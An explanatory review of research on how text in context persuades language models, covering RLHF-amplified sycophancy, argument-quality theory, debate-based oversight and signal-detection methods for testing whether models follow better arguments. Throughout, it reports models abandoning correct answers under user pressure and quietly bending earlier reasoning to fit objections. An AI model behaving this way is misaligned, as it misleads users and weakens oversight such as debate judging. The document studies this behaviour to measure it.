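# What persuades a language model, and whether the better argument wins

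## Persuasion, argument quality and the case for debate

In research on large language models, persuasion means changing a model's answer by adding an argument to the text it reads. A language model is a program, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, that has learned from a very large body of writing to predict how a text continues. The persuader is the person or model that argues for an answer, and the receiver is the model whose answer may change. A judge is a receiver, human or machine, that is given two opposing sides and must pick one.

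A useful receiver changes its answer when the argument is good. If it never changed its answer, nobody could correct it or update it with a newer document, and if it changed its answer for every argument, it would end up repeating whoever wrote last. Argument quality means how well an argument supports its conclusion. A surface cue is a feature, such as length, confident tone or repetition, that can make a text more persuasive without adding any support. Either can produce the same changed answer, so an observer can learn little from the change alone.

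### Why text in the context changes an answer

A language model stores facts from its training in its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Its context is all the text it is given when it answers, including instructions, documents, earlier turns of the conversation and the question itself. The model uses both to compute the probability of each possible next word, and nothing in that computation strictly separates text that should inform the answer from text that should not. An argument is part of the context, so it can change the answer if it shifts those probabilities far enough.

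Researchers call a clash between a model's stored knowledge and its context a knowledge conflict. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) gives the example of a question that follows the statement that the capital of France is London. Here the model should answer from its stored knowledge, but in other cases it should answer from the context. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) points out that Argentina's men were football world champions only until the 2026 final, so a model with older training data needs the context to correct it.

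Models are much more likely to follow a false passage if it is written fluently. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reviews earlier work in which models tended to resist passages where one name had been crudely swapped for another, but followed fluent false passages 96% of the time. Models can also change their answers without being persuaded. The same review reports that irrelevant text placed before a question led six models to disregard their learned answers in over 60% of cases.

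### How training on approval favours agreement

Before release, developers adjust the raw predictor through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They collect human comparisons between pairs of responses, train a reward model to predict which response people prefer, and then adjust the language model towards high-scoring responses. If people tend to prefer responses that agree with them, the reward model learns that preference. The language model then becomes sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with a person's view because they hold it, whatever their reasons. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found sycophancy in five assistants. They also found that both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic response to a correct one.

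Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how training can enlarge such a lean. In an idealised version of RLHF, the probability of response *y* to prompt *x* after training is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{base}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

where π_base is the model before this stage, *r* is the reward and β is the strength of the optimisation. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false claim 20% of the time beforehand, and every agreeing response scores one point more than every correcting one. (In the usual reward model, a one-point gap corresponds to raters choosing the agreeing response 73% of the time.) With β = 1 the odds of agreement grow by a factor of *e*, about 2.7, and the rate rises from 20% to about 40%. With β = 2 it reaches 65%. A model that never agreed with the claim beforehand gives training nothing to amplify.

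Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favor agreeing with a mistaken user. They took prompts in which a user states a false belief or wrongly doubts a right answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored the responses with these models. The agreeing responses had a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Sampling several responses and keeping the best-scoring one made sycophancy more common on those prompts and rarer on the rest.

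A public case fits this account. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become more eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several probable causes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which weakened the company's main reward signal. The company had changed several things at once, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of the new signal.

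Raters are only partly to blame, though. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) graded responses in three collections of human preferences. In two of them, raters chose the more agreeable response more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 and 8.6 percentage points; in the third the gap was 1.5 points. Much of this preference appeared where the user was right and agreement was the proper response. When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, the results varied by collection. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, an open website for comparing models, favoured agreement by 23.4 points, while annotators whom another project had recruited across five countries leaned against it by 2.3 points. This is consistent with the reward-model experiment, where correction won on most prompts. The bias seems limited to certain questions and raters,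 but optimisation can still enlarge it there.

### Reasons, speakers and majorities

Suppose a receiver answers A, reads a message in favour of B, and switches. The message may have given a good reason for B, or the receiver may have deferred to the speaker or to the number of others who favoured B. Deference can be reasonable, because the word of a usually reliable source is evidence even without an argument, and so is agreement among people who looked into the matter independently. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, therefore judge a change of answer by the support available when the model made it, whether or not the new answer proves correct.

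One way to pull reasons and speakers apart is to ask for probabilities. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, did so on questions with no settled answer, such as how a negotiation will end. Their yardstick is Bayes' rule, which fixes how far evidence *E* should move a belief in outcome *X*:

$$P(X \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid X)\,P(X)}{P(E \mid X)\,P(X) + P(E \mid \neg X)\,(1 - P(X))}$$

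If a model puts the chance of a deal at 30%, and rates a piece of news as 80% likely if a deal is coming and 20% likely if not, the news should raise its estimate to 63%. Suppose it reports 63% on the news alone, 70% when the prompt adds that somebody else expects a deal, and 85% when the prompt says instead that the user expects one. The rise from 70% to 85% is due to the opinion being the user's. Atwell and colleagues found shifts of this kind across several models. Their comparison may understate the effect because, as they acknowledge, mentioning somebody else's opinion already hints at what the user thinks.

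Shapira and colleagues doubt that the model makes that extra step in order to please. They took factual questions that four frontier models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered correctly and added a claim for a wrong option. An unsupported claim moved the models more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, but a seemingly credible outside source moved them far more than the user did. Telling the models that the user would see the answer, rather than only a private grader, made little difference. The researchers conclude that the model gives the user's assertion too much weight as evidence. However, they tested only finished models, and training on approval could still have caused the excess weight.

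Sycophancy and useful updating rise and fall together in these results, which is a practical worry. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, against 78% for Claude Sonnet 5, averaged over questions the models had first got right and first got wrong. But when revision was warranted, Opus 5 followed a credible source only 27% of the time, against 98% for Sonnet 5. In two smaller open models, setting to zero 1,000 weights that supported sycophancy also made the models less responsive to correct information from reliable sources. A model with a low sycophancy score may therefore be discerning or merely stubborn.

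Social psychologists distinguish informational conformity, which means treating other people's answers as clues to the right one, from normative conformity, which means going along with the majority to avoid conflict or win acceptance. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) isolated normative conformity by using a vote with no right answer, on whether a meeting of 20 should display an apple or a banana. The prompt gave the model a private preference for one fruit and reported that colleagues favoured the other. Four of six models switched to their colleagues' choice more often when the ballot carried their names than when it was anonymous. Naming the ballot had little effect on GPT-5.1, but it switched much more often when the vote would count in a later evaluation.

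Being watched made a difference in the fruit experiment but hardly any on the factual questions. The two experiments used different models, but they also set different tasks. Shapira and colleagues told their models that only factual correctness would count. Social pressure may have the most influence when nothing else determines the answer.

### What makes an argument good

A "strong argument" can mean one that wins people over or one that ought to. Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017), in *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language*, sorted theories of argument quality into a taxonomy with three main branches: cogency (logic), effectiveness (rhetoric) and reasonableness (exchange between opponents). The taxonomy also has 11 narrower dimensions and an overall score, for a total of 15. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) still uses the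 three branches when it has models compare arguments. Strict logical soundness is different from cogency, so there are four meanings of "strong" to keep distinct.

| Meaning | An argument has it when | Can the conclusion be false? |
|---|---|---|
| Logical soundness | its premises are true and the conclusion follows from them | No |
| Strength of evidence (cogency) | its premises deserve belief, bear on the conclusion and together give enough reason to accept it | Yes |
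| Rhetorical effectiveness | it persuades its audience | Yes |
| Reasonableness in exchange | it helps to resolve the disagreement, in a manner the audience accepts, and answers the objections one can foresee | Yes |

Soundness is the clearest standard but the hardest to apply outside mathematics. New information can overturn most everyday arguments, and it is often unclear whether a premise is true. Wachsmuth and colleagues therefore ask whether a premise is worthy of belief rather than whether it is true.

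Judging arguments by their effectiveness raises a different problem, because if a good argument is defined as one that persuades, good arguments persuade by definition. Effectiveness also includes emotional appeal and how trustworthy the author seems, both of which can vary while the support for the claim stays the same. *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?* (Rescala, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) reports that models matched humans at telling strong arguments from weak ones. Its data came from online debates and the votes on them, so the result concerns predicting what convinces people and leaves open whether the models can recognise sound reasoning.

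Raters also have trouble separating cogency from effectiveness. Three experts scored 304 short arguments for Wachsmuth and colleagues, and their ratings of the two correlated at 0.81. Good reasoning may indeed persuade people. But the experts were only estimating effectiveness, as nobody measured whether the arguments changed anyone's mind, and they may have rated arguments as more persuasive because they found them logical.

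### Quality and truth

Of these meanings, only soundness guarantees a true conclusion. Someone might argue that the 8:05 train will leave on time because it has done so on each of the last 300 weekdays. That is a good argument, but its conclusion is false if a signal failure delays the train that day. A bad argument can also have a true conclusion, as when someone argues that the train will leave on time because eight is a lucky number, and it does.

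A receiver that always followed the better argument would have been wrong about Tuesday. Counting right answers after persuasion therefore does not measure sensitivity to reasons, though the two should correlate over many questions if better evidence usually favours the truth. The alternative is to have people rate the arguments, but such ratings are noisy.

Part of the noise in ratings comes from honest disagreement between raters. In *Argument Quality Assessment in the Age of Instruction-Following Large Language Models*, Wachsmuth, Lapesa and colleagues (2024) discuss the claim that Mark Twain "captured the essence of everyday midwest American English" as a defence of leaving racial slurs in his novel. Readers will judge that claim differently depending on their background. The choice of raters also changes the standard. In *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment*,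 Romberg, Maurer and colleagues (2025) found only moderate agreement among experts, and far less when students and crowd workers were included.

Experts' scores can also reflect surface cues such as length. Wachsmuth and Werner (2020), in *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments*, trained simple statistical models to predict the experts' ratings of those 304 arguments. Measures of length alone predicted overall quality about as well as all eight of their feature types combined. On a three-point scale, the average error was 0.36 for length alone, 0.37 for all the features, and 0.45 for always guessing the mean. Longer arguments may deserve higher ratings because giving reasons takes words, but a receiver that merely preferred longer texts would agree with these experts more often than it should.

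### The proposal for debate

Debate-based oversight, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, supervises AI by having systems argue opposite answers before a judge who could not settle the question alone. Each side is meant to expose the flaws in the other's case, so that the judge only has to weigh arguments rather than solve the problem. The method depends on the true answer usually having the better argument and on the judge usually choosing that argument. If the true answer has the better argument in 80% of debates, and the judge picks the better argument 75% of the time regardless of which side has it, the judge reaches the truth in 65% of debates (0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25). A judge who responds only to confidence or length does no better than chance when both sides can supply these equally well.

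## How to test whether a model follows the better argument

Debate-based oversight depends on how often a judge picks the better argument. To test whether a judge, or any other model, follows the better argument, a tester records its answer, shows it an argument of known quality, asks again, and compares any change with what happens when the model sees no argument. Choices at each step can make a model look more or less discerning than it is.

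### The starting answer

The tester first asks the model every question without an argument. Otherwise, an error the model would have made anyway looks like persuasion. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) gave models a student's correct work on an engineering problem, along with the student's insistence that it was wrong. The raw scores overstated sycophancy in weaker models because they included problems those models couldn't solve alone. On problems they had solved alone, the proprietary models rejected the correct work 12.4% of the time. Gemini 4 Argon did so least often, at 1.6%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro most often, at 25.5%.

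A right answer may also be a lucky guess. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) told 23 open-weight models that several other models unanimously disagreed with them. They estimate that guesses made up about 12% of the correct answers on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and up to 57% on GPQA, a much harder science exam.

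Asking a model the same question many times shows how firm its answer is. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, drew 21 answers from each model on each of 240 short moral scenarios before a simulated user pushed back. The user's contrary opinion changed answers about 40 percentage points more often where at least four of the 21 answers had differed from the rest than where all 21 agreed. A receiver will therefore look steadier if the test uses questions it already answers consistently. Whether the receiver starts out neutral also matters. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), the persuader's skill made less difference when the receiver had no position to defend.

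### Crossing quality with truth

The quality of the arguments should vary independently of whether their conclusions are true. A strictly sound argument can't have a false conclusion, so "good" here means cogent, or well supported, for someone who has no other information. One example is the question of whether Rome or London gets more rain in a year, to which the answer is Rome.

| Argument | Example | Receiver A | Receiver B |
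|---|---|---|---|
| Good, true conclusion | Rome's wettest month brings far more rain than London's, so Rome gets more rain. | 80% | 80% |
| Flawed, true conclusion | Rome is the older city, so Rome gets more rain. | 30% | 80% |
| Good, false conclusion | London has more rainy days than Rome, so London gets more rain. | 80% | 30% |
| Flawed, false conclusion | London has more inhabitants, so London gets more rain. | 30% | 30% |

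The percentages are invented acceptance rates for two imaginary receivers. Receiver A's acceptance depends only on the reasons given, and Receiver B's depends only on its own guess about the answer.

If a receiver accepts a good argument for a true conclusion, we learn little, because it could have relied on either the argument or what it already knew. A flawed argument for a true conclusion tests whether the receiver will accept a right answer for a bad reason. The argument about London's rainy days tests whether it follows evidence that points to a false conclusion, as a reasonable receiver would. Accepting a flawed argument for a false conclusion is simply a failure.

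Arguing well is usually easier for a true answer than for a false one. A test that varies only truth therefore tends to compare the top row with the bottom row, where both receivers score 80% and 30% respectively. The receivers differ only in the middle rows. The effect of quality is the difference in score between good and flawed arguments for the same conclusion, which is 50 points for Receiver A and zero for Receiver B. The London argument is a fair test only if the receiver doesn't know the annual totals, because a receiver that knows them has an excellent reason to reject the argument.

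Existing tests often fill only part of this table. In *Truth or Sophistry?*, Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) wrote 19,492 fallacious arguments, all for false answers, so a model that ignored every argument would get a perfect score on their measure. To fill the second row, a tester can use a prompt from *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026), which instructs a model to give a correct answer with an incorrect explanation and not to hint at the error. The third row is harder to fill, partly because the model writing the arguments may refuse. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) ran nine published persuasion tests on the same 15 models. The models refused mostly on the manipulation tasks, and these refusals made the rankings agree less. If a model is reluctant to write an argument, the argument may be weak for reasons unrelated to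 its conclusion.

Someone also has to confirm that the good arguments are good, preferably without knowing which answer is right. Using a model for this is risky. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) gave 14 models short logical deductions whose conclusions either fitted or contradicted common belief. Twelve judged the logic more accurately when the conclusion fitted common belief, and the average gap across all 14 was 10.8 points. Some of the stronger models had gaps of about one point, so the risk depends on which model does the grading. Persuasiveness ratings can't replace this check either. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026), language models were rated more persuasive than humans but did much worse on logic.

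### Matching length and style

Good and flawed arguments need to be equally long, because length can affect how good an argument seems. But padding the shorter one can introduce another difference between them. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) inserted true but irrelevant sentences into otherwise coherent reasoning, and nearly all their model judges became more likely to reject the answer. Inserting false sentences in the same places had a larger effect.

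A safer test changes only the inferential step of an argument and keeps its tone, source and length the same. Huang and Zhang did something close to this with arithmetic. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked calculations as if it had written them, some correct and some with an error in one round, and then had a user dispute the result. Depending on the user's wording, the model corrected the faulty calculations in 57% or 38% of its replies and abandoned the correct ones in only 6% or 4%. This is encouraging, but the faulty calculations also led to wrong answers, so the test did not separate the quality of the reasoning from the truth of the conclusion.

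### Correction, misleading and accuracy

The simplest results to report are two rates. The correction rate *c* is the share of initially wrong answers that become right after an argument for the right answer. The misleading rate *m* is the share of initially right answers that become wrong after an argument for a wrong answer. If *a* is the starting accuracy and every answer meets an argument against it, accuracy afterwards is

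$$a(1-m) + (1-a)c$$

Suppose a receiver answers 200 questions and gets 120 right, so that *a* is 60%. With *c* at 75%, it corrects 60 of its 80 wrong answers. With *m* at 50%, it gives up 60 of its 120 right answers. It has changed 120 answers, but its accuracy is still 60%. Measuring only accuracy would miss these changes, and counting only the changes would not show that half were corrections and half were new errors.

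Accuracy rises only if *(1−a)c* is greater than *am*. At a starting accuracy of 60%, *c* must be more than 1.5 times *m*, and at 90% more than nine times *m*. The same receiver can therefore gain accuracy from arguments on hard questions and lose it on easy ones.

Accuracy can rise even when the receiver is slightly more likely to spoil a right answer than to fix a wrong one. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five copies of GPT-4o answer multiple-choice questions, kept the questions on which the copies disagreed, and asked each copy to reconsider without showing it anything new. By their counts, the model spoiled 24% of its right answers and fixed 22% of its wrong ones. Accuracy still rose from 36.9% to 42.2% because the model had started with far more wrong answers than right ones.

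### Telling discernment from readiness to move

A receiver can have a high correction rate because it recognises good arguments or because it gives way to most arguments. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals, separates these. Let *H* be the share of good arguments that change the receiver's answer and *F* the share of flawed arguments that do. With *z* as the function that turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve (50% becomes 0, and 84% becomes about 1), *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the two standard measures, here with λ for the criterion to avoid a second *c*:

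$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad \lambda = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

Sensitivity, *d′*, measures how well the receiver tells good arguments from flawed ones. The criterion, λ, measures how strongly it tends to reject arguments, whether good or flawed. If one receiver accepts 80% of good arguments and 60% of flawed ones, and another accepts 40% and 20%, both have a *d′* of 0.59. Their criteria are −0.55 and +0.55, so they differ only in how readily they accept arguments. A developer who turned the first into the second would have made it harder to persuade but no better at telling good arguments from flawed ones.

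A rate of exactly 0% or 100% makes *z* infinite. The usual remedy is to add 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total, as *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) did for refusals. A receiver that accepts none of 20 flawed arguments then has an *F* of 0.5/21, or 2.4%.

In the experiment with unanimous peers, Hussain and Nielbo tried a prompt known as Reflection. The share of right MMLU answers that the models kept rose from 74.9% to 82.8%, but the share of wrong answers they corrected when the peers were right fell from 59.6% to 44.3%. If corrections count as hits and lost right answers as false alarms, those averages imply that λ rose from 0.21 to 0.55 while *d′* fell from 0.91 to 0.80. In subjects where the models could work out the answer, such as mathematics, having them reason step by step before answering raised *d′* from 0.87 to 1.37 and hardly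 changed λ.

However, a *d′* computed from corrections and lost answers does not measure sensitivity to arguments, because the peers only asserted their answers and gave no reasoning for the models to assess. The models were probably less sure of their wrong answers, and so gave them up more easily. To measure sensitivity to argument quality, *H* has to come from good arguments and *F* from flawed arguments for the same conclusion, on the same questions.

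The questions should also be hard enough to leave room for errors of both kinds. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), five models checked restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. Each recommendation came with an account of how it had been verified, and the researchers varied how thorough the described verification was. The checkers caught at least 99% of the bad recommendations throughout. But as the accounts grew more detailed, the most susceptible checker went from rejecting 58% of the correct recommendations to rejecting 96%. Chen and colleagues interpret this as a shift in criterion, with no loss in the ability to tell bad recommendations from correct ones. That is plausible, but when the share of bad recommendations caught is already near 100%, it has no room to rise, so rejecting more correct ones tends to lower *d′* as well.

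### Controls

The most basic control is to ask the model again without sending it a message. In the experiment by Hao and colleagues, GPT-4o changed 37% of its answers when it reconsidered alone and 47% when it saw which answers its peers had chosen. In more than half of the cases where it changed its answer after seeing its peers' choices, it had also changed its answer alone, though not always to the same option. The baseline varies by model, so a study can't simply borrow it from another. It was 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 74% for Qwen3-Plus. These figures come from questions on which copies of the model had already disagreed, and would presumably be lower on a random selection.

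The wording of the request also matters. On GPQA-Diamond, a hard subset of the science exam, a plain instruction to answer again changed 8.8% of answers, and an instruction to reconsider changed 16.7%. When Hao and colleagues made three identical calls with no earlier answer in the context, 22.4% of the paired answers differed, so one run per question isn't enough. *Confident but Conflicted* (2026) gives a good example of repeated runs, sampling every combination of four levels of source authority and four levels of evidence quality ten times. A fresh call is a poor baseline for a continued conversation, because the earlier answer seems to make the model less likely to change its mind. Huang and Zhang therefore replay the same transcript twice, once with the user's line and once without it, and take the difference.

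The rate at which peers correct a model and the rate at which they mislead it each need their own baseline, and the choice of baseline can reverse a conclusion. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) found that, compared with divided peers, unanimous wrong peers raised harmful changes much more than unanimous right peers raised helpful ones. Hao and colleagues found that models adopted right answers from peers more often than wrong ones, by 8.8 points, after adjusting for how many peers shared the model's original answer. Both findings can be true because the first is about the increase over a baseline and the second is about the overall rate.

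Comparing an argument with a bare assertion, which names the answer but gives no reason, shows how much of the change in a model's answer is due to the argument itself. Shen and colleagues first present the false claim alone, drop any question on which the model accepts it, and only then present the fallacious argument. The model has therefore already seen the claim when it reads the argument, so repetition may contribute to the effect. Testing the assertion and the argument in separate conversations avoids this. The assertion must also name the same answer as the argument, because a vague challenge is a different kind of pressure. In Huang and Zhang's moral scenarios, a user's fairly confident contrary opinion moved GPT-5 mini by 38 points, while a mild expression of doubt moved it by 5. Across ten models, susceptibility to opinions was almost unrelated to susceptibility to doubts.

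A model may still respond to how an argument looks, so another control replaces the argument's content. Hao and colleagues chose 500 cases in which GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead. In each case, they had one peer support the same wrong answer in four different ways. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model adopted that answer.

| Message | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
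|---|---|---|---|
| Names the answer | 64.4 | 20.0 | 23.4 |
| Asserts that the answer is correct | 64.8 | 23.8 | 37.8 |
| Adds generic text that does not solve the question | 78.2 | 11.8 | 36.4 |
| Gives a plausible but wrong explanation | 87.0 | 37.2 | 54.4 |

Generic text with no bearing on the answer raised GPT-4o's compliance by 13 points and lowered DeepSeek-V4-Flash's by 12. All three models adopted the wrong answer most often when the explanation addressed the question. Length could account for part of the difference, because the generic text added about 130 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the explanation about another 100. Every message supported a wrong answer, so the experiment also can't show whether a good explanation would have been more persuasive than a bad one.

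Length and form seem to matter even without an argument. When Huang and Zhang put a model's own reasons into its earlier reply, the model became slightly less likely to give way. Filler of the same length that claimed careful thought but offered no argument had much of the same effect.

Testers should control for order whenever the model reads more than one item. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), models acting as jurors became much less likely to convict when weak evidence followed strong evidence, although the order should make no difference to a Bayesian. The order of questions can also mislead testers. In *DERELAB* (2026), one model appeared free of confirmation bias only because of the order in which the researchers asked the questions. According to *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026),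 a study of competing advocates in legal cases, most earlier work used one-sided tests. In a two-sided test, testers should run every pair of arguments in both orders.

### Stated answers, probabilities and belief probes

A model's stated answer is easy to score and is what a user sees, but the answer format can distort the result. Huang and Zhang asked yes/no questions in opposite phrasings, so a consistent model would say yes to one and no to the other. User pressure pushed several models towards "no" on both, by up to 26 points. With only one phrasing, part of that shift would have looked like persuasion. Asking for the verdict in a full reply, or averaging over both phrasings, reduces this distortion.

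Stated answers also hide changes in confidence that don't change the answer. A receiver whose probability for the right answer falls from 95% to 55% may still give that answer. Token probabilities, the model's own probabilities for the next piece of text, reveal these changes, and they allow a tester to run all four kinds of argument on one question, whatever the starting answer. If a provider doesn't release them, repeated sampling gives a rough estimate. They can also show how complete a switch is. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026), models that abandoned a right answer gave their new wrong answer an average probability of 0.92. When asked to justify the switch, they usually cited the content of the question and didn't mention the text that the researchers had inserted, so a model's explanation is weak evidence of what persuaded it.

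A belief probe is a fixed question that the tester puts to the model separately from the conversation, usually about how far it agrees with a statement. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) used a seven-point scale and combined it with token probabilities. If *p*ₖ is the probability of option *k*, the score is

$$b = \sum_{k=1}^{7} p_k\,\frac{k-1}{6}$$

which runs from 0 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. A model that puts 60% on option 4 and 40% on option 3 scores 0.43. If the 40% moves to option 5, the score becomes 0.57, although option 4 is still the most likely answer.

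The experiment placed copies of a model in simulated social networks of 18 to 42 members, where one or two persuaders argued about policy for ten rounds. With a single persuader, 69–83% of the other members moved at least 0.10 towards the persuader's side in four of the five networks. Members rarely mentioned this in their posts. Only 12.4% of messages showed a softening of view, 0.18% an explicit reversal and 0.11% a hardening, so anyone who monitored the posts alone would have missed most of the movement.

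The setting partly explains that gap, since nobody asked the members to announce a change of mind, and people on social media seldom do so either. The probe's later scores may also partly reflect earlier ones, because the simulation wrote each member's current score into its character description.

If a model can take actions, a tester should record them as well as its stated beliefs. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025), GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted in 72.7% of cases when a persuader supplied relevant facts. Its behaviour also changed, by about the same amount whichever persuasion technique was used.

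## Whether reasons persuade, and whether they must be sound

Reasons persuade language models. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2026), people and models rated plausibility on matters of common sense, and model-written arguments for and against moved both groups' ratings. Whether the reasons have to be sound is a harder question, because a persuader with bad reasons may do just as well.

### Adding reasons to an answer

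Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, compared objections that named the same answer but gave different amounts of reasoning for it. They drew 300 multiple-choice questions from each of five collections covering common sense, logic, medicine and general academic knowledge. Eight models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek reasoned step by step to an answer. When another model had reached a different answer, the researchers turned its reasoning into a user's objection. The original answer was right and the objection wrong in about half of these cases, and the objection was right and the original answer wrong in the rest. Nobody wrote the wrong objections to deceive, so they resemble a real user's honest mistakes.

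Three of the objections had a formal tone. One gave the other model's full reasoning, one gave the same reasoning with half its sentences cut, and one gave only the other model's answer. The other three objections sounded like casual remarks. In a separate test, the model saw both answers side by side, each with its reasoning, and picked one. The table gives averages over the eight models, in per cent. Its last column is *d′*, calculated from the average misleading and correction rates.

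| Challenge | Switched | Misleading rate | Correction rate | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 56.1 | 45.2 | 66.4 | 0.54 |
| Half of the reasoning | 43.3 | 34.3 | 51.9 | 0.45 |
| Answer only | 24.1 | 16.4 | 31.7 | 0.50 |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 53.8 | 42.5 | 64.5 | 0.56 |
| One point of disagreement, casually put | 48.6 | 38.1 | 58.8 | 0.53 |
| "The answer should be C." | 84.5 | 75.7 | 92.9 | 0.77 |
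| Both answers side by side | 43.6 | 31.1 | 55.7 | 0.64 |

In the formal style, every model switched more often when given more reasoning. Full reasoning more than doubled the average switching rate, and reasoning with half its sentences missing came close to doing the same. But the added reasoning increased switching almost as much for wrong objections as for right ones. On average, *d′* barely changed, meaning the models got little better at choosing when to switch. Between the answer-only and full versions, however, GPT-4.1's *d′* rose from about 0.5 to 0.7, while DeepSeek V3's fell from about 0.8 to 0.5.

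The results also varied by subject. Averaged over the different objections, the correction rate was 27 points higher than the misleading rate on MMLU, the general exam, but only 12 points higher on logic puzzles and 10 on common-sense questions. The low figure for logic is surprising, because a reader can check those answers by reasoning alone.

### Why an objection works better in conversation

Seven of the eight models switched answers more often when a user presented the full reasoning in conversation than when the models compared the two answers side by side. Llama-3.3-70B gave up 80% of its right answers in conversation and 43% in the side-by-side comparison. Only GPT-4o mini switched less often in conversation.

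Kim and Khashabi attribute the difference to conversational framing, which fits what is known about sycophancy. An objection may also itself be evidence, since people usually object when they think something is wrong, and a neutral comparison lacks that signal. Order could also contribute, because the objection comes last in a conversation. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found that when two messages suggested answers to an arithmetic problem, the later one had more influence. The cause probably isn't that the model sees its own earlier answer, since Huang and Zhang's results suggest that this makes a model less likely to change it.

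Another difference between the prompts could explain part of the gap. The side-by-side prompt included an instruction to analyse both lines of reasoning before choosing. The formal objections required the model to reply with a letter in a fixed format, which left it little room to examine the argument. To separate these explanations, a tester would have to ask for the same analysis in both settings and change only the speaker or the order.

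Kim and Khashabi advise users who want to correct a model to open a new session and present the disagreement as an evaluation, but the gain is modest. If half the original answers are right, the average rates imply a final accuracy of about 62% when the model evaluates the answers side by side, 61% when the user gives full reasoning in conversation, and 59% when the user only says "The answer should be C."

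### How good reasoning and blunt wording can both persuade

Kim and Khashabi also tested whether better reasoning was more persuasive. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash score both sides' reasoning out of 25 in 319 of the full-reasoning cases. When the model switched answers, the objection scored 0.89 points higher than the original answer on average. When it kept its answer, the original scored 2.58 points higher. The scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 7. If their distribution was roughly bell-shaped, the objection would be relatively stronger in a randomly chosen case where the model switched than in one where it didn't about 64% of the time.

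Even that may overstate the effect of the reasoning, because some of the link between an argument's quality and its success could come simply from its answer being right. The scoring rubric included how plausible the premises were and how well the facts supported them, so arguments for right answers probably scored higher. The models also switched to right answers more often than to wrong ones under every kind of challenge, including those without any reasoning.

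Blunt wording had a much larger effect. "The answer should be C" persuaded the models 84.5% of the time, compared with 24.1% for the formal message that only named the answer. But the two differed in more than tone. The formal message included a request to take the model's earlier analysis into account, which the blunt one lacked. A model could also read the blunt sentence as an instruction or as a correction from someone with the answer key.

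These findings are compatible because the wording of an objection can determine how often models give way overall, while the quality of the reasoning still affects which objections succeed. In signal detection terms, wording mainly moves the criterion, λ, and models switch more readily when λ is lower. It was +0.73 for the formal answer-only message, −0.15 for full reasoning and −1.08 for the blunt assertion.

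Kim and Khashabi conclude that casual assertiveness makes models change right and wrong answers indiscriminately, because the correction rate exceeded the misleading rate by only 17 points. The averages don't fully support this. Nearly all the wrong answers changed, which left little room for a bigger gap, and *d′* was higher for the blunt assertion than for full reasoning, both in the averages and in five of the eight models individually. With no reasons to assess, the models presumably kept the answers they were most confident in. Llama-3.3-70B does fit the conclusion, since it gave up 97.5% of its right answers and 97.8% of its wrong ones.

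Suppose a model starts at 90% accuracy and a user bluntly contradicts every answer, right or wrong. At the average rates above, its accuracy would fall to 31%. The real fall would probably be smaller, because those rates come from questions on which models disagreed. The conversation logs also gave readers little sign that a model had given way, because the models seldom apologised for changing an answer and instead discarded or bent their earlier reasoning to fit the user's objection.

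### Relevance and style

An earlier study had suggested that a text's style has little effect on whether it persuades a model. For *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) had GPT-4 write contentious yes/no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and then searched the web for pages on each side. Five models each read one paragraph for "yes" and one for "no" and answered using only those texts. A paragraph's win rate was the share of its pairings in which the model's answer agreed with it. The researchers ran every pair in both orders and matched each paragraph with at least five from the other side.

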